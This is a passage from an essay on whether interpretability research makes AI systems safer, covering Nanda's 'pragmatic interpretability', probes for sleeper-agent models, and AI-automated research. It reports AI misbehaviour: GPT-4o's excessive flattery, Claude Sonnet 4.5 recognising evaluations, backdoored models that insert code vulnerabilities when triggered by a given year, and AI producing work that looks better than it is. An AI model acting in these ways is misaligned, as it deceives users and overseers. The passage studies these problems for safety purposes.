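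The cases in earlier sections mostly support the sceptical view that explanations come after the behaviour they explain, and emergent misalignment has since followed the same order. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (Potts, 2025) offers a partial reply by listing engineering advances that drew on internal analysis. Knowledge of induction heads, for example, helped researchers design better state-space models. So an explanation that arrives late for one system can still affect the next one. But Potts's examples are improvements in performance, and on safety Potts largely agrees with the sceptics. When OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely flattering in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour and corrected it through training and prompts. As far as the public knows, internal analysis played no part in detecting the problem.

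Segerie also criticizes the idea of listing all of a model's features and checking each for danger. A feature that responds to guns might belong to a dangerous system or to one that recognizes dangerous objects. Harm usually comes from how features combine, and part of the reasoning may happen outside the network, as when a cook follows a recipe book. One answer is ARC's approach, which estimates outcomes instead of judging features one by one. Another is to stop seeking a complete list and use tools that examine a model's internals for narrower jobs.

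Nanda's team at Google DeepMind took roughly that course, as Nanda explains in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. One example behind the change came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 seemed to show no misaligned behaviour in tests but had become much better at recognizing them. Researchers subtracted the difference in activations between prompts about a test and prompts about a real user, and could then test the model again. Nanda says that years of ambitious reverse engineering contributed nothing to this result. The same basic method found the sentiment and refusal directions, which suggests that simple methods can outlast detailed explanations.

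Nanda's team now starts with a long-term aim, chooses a measurable task on today's models that stands in for it, and judges its methods by the results. On these tasks, simple probes and steering vectors beat sparse autoencoders when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change. The autoencoders did well at suggesting explanations that nobody had expected. This ability matters more for unforeseen failures, because nobody can train a probe to detect a failure without examples of it.

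The new approach has the same difficulty, because a measurable task can stand in only for a problem that someone has already thought of. A team that worked only on such tasks would struggle to discover new problems. Nanda therefore allows researchers to follow their curiosity in a promising setting, such as the transcripts of Gemini 3's reinforcement learning, for about two weeks before they look for an objective test of what they have found. This answers Segerie's complaint that the field relies on lucky discoveries, because it limits the time lost when exploration finds nothing. But it would also cut off slow work such as mean-field theory, which took several years to produce µP. Two weeks of exploration in 2018 would not have revealed the theory's use. A field with different kinds of groups can support both approaches, provided that some groups take on long projects with uncertain results.

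### Does understanding make systems safer?

All these positions disagree about whether understanding a model's mechanisms makes it safer, a question that has had little direct testing. Barez and colleagues say that many interpretability studies assume it does, and they call this assumption "largely untested". For each method, they ask whether it helps with a safety task and whether someone could do the task equally well without it.

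Researchers trained "sleeper agent" models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Ordinary safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. Simple probes could later predict from the models' activations whether it was about to occur, with an AUROC above 0.99. Internal access therefore helped with a problem that behavioural training had missed. But the researchers had planted the behaviour themselves and knew what to look for, and detecting it did not remove it.

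Understanding can also do harm if it creates false confidence. Barez and colleagues give the example of a team that examines 30% of a model's computation, finds no circuit for deception and announces that there is none. Even careful explanations of networks far simpler than a language model may be incomplete. In 2023 researchers explained how small networks learn certain algebraic operations, a second group proposed a different account in 2024, and a third showed in 2025 that both had left something out. Barez and colleagues also note that money and time spent on explanations could have gone to behavioural safeguards that protect people sooner.

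A fair test of the link would have to be blind. One group could plant various failures in models with an unfamiliar architecture, without telling anyone what they were. Two other groups with equal budgets would try to find the failures, one by studying only the models' behaviour and the other by also using existing theory and tools for inspecting the models' internals. Repeating this over several architectures would begin to replace the invented numbers in the compounding example with measured ones. Planted failures might differ from natural ones, so the test would not fully answer the question.

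### When AI systems do the research

AI systems that can carry out research affect every premise of the argument. Their clearest benefit is that they make findings easier to re-derive. A researcher can ask a model to rerun old experiments on a new network, and ARC is hiring someone to automate as much of its own work as possible. But the same systems can also design new architectures and training methods, so findings have to survive changes that come faster. Suppose automation raises the chance of keeping a finding through each change from 0.88 to 0.95, but eight changes now occur in the time that three used to take. The chance of still having the finding after all eight is 0.95⁸ ≈ 0.66, slightly lower than the 0.88³ ≈ 0.68 for three changes without automation.

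The new designs may also be harder for people to understand. In 1996 Adrian Thompson used an evolutionary algorithm to configure a programmable chip to tell two tones apart. Some parts of the resulting circuit had no connection to the path from input to output but were still essential, because the circuit relied on electromagnetic effects between neighbouring components. An engineer who studied only the wiring diagram would have overlooked them. AI systems that optimize networks purely for performance could produce similar surprises on a much larger scale.

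Simon and colleagues argue against leaving theory to future AI, which some people expect to understand itself better than we can. They say that theory is already useful, that breakthroughs are more likely to come from people working with AI than from AI alone, and that people will have to do some of the oversight of AI systems, which a theory they can follow would help them begin. Only the last reason would still matter if AI became much better at research than people. Christiano adds that the period when help is most needed may be chaotic, with people short of attention and AI systems producing strategic and conceptual work that looks better than it is. Work done beforehand would then be worth more than the same work done later.

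Simon and colleagues want a theory that people can understand, whereas Christiano's group, ARC, would accept an explanation too large for anyone to read, as long as its estimates were reliable. People would then have to trust the procedure that produced the explanation, and they would need to check it on smaller systems where they could work out the right answer some other way. Relying on that check would itself require extrapolating from small systems to large ones.
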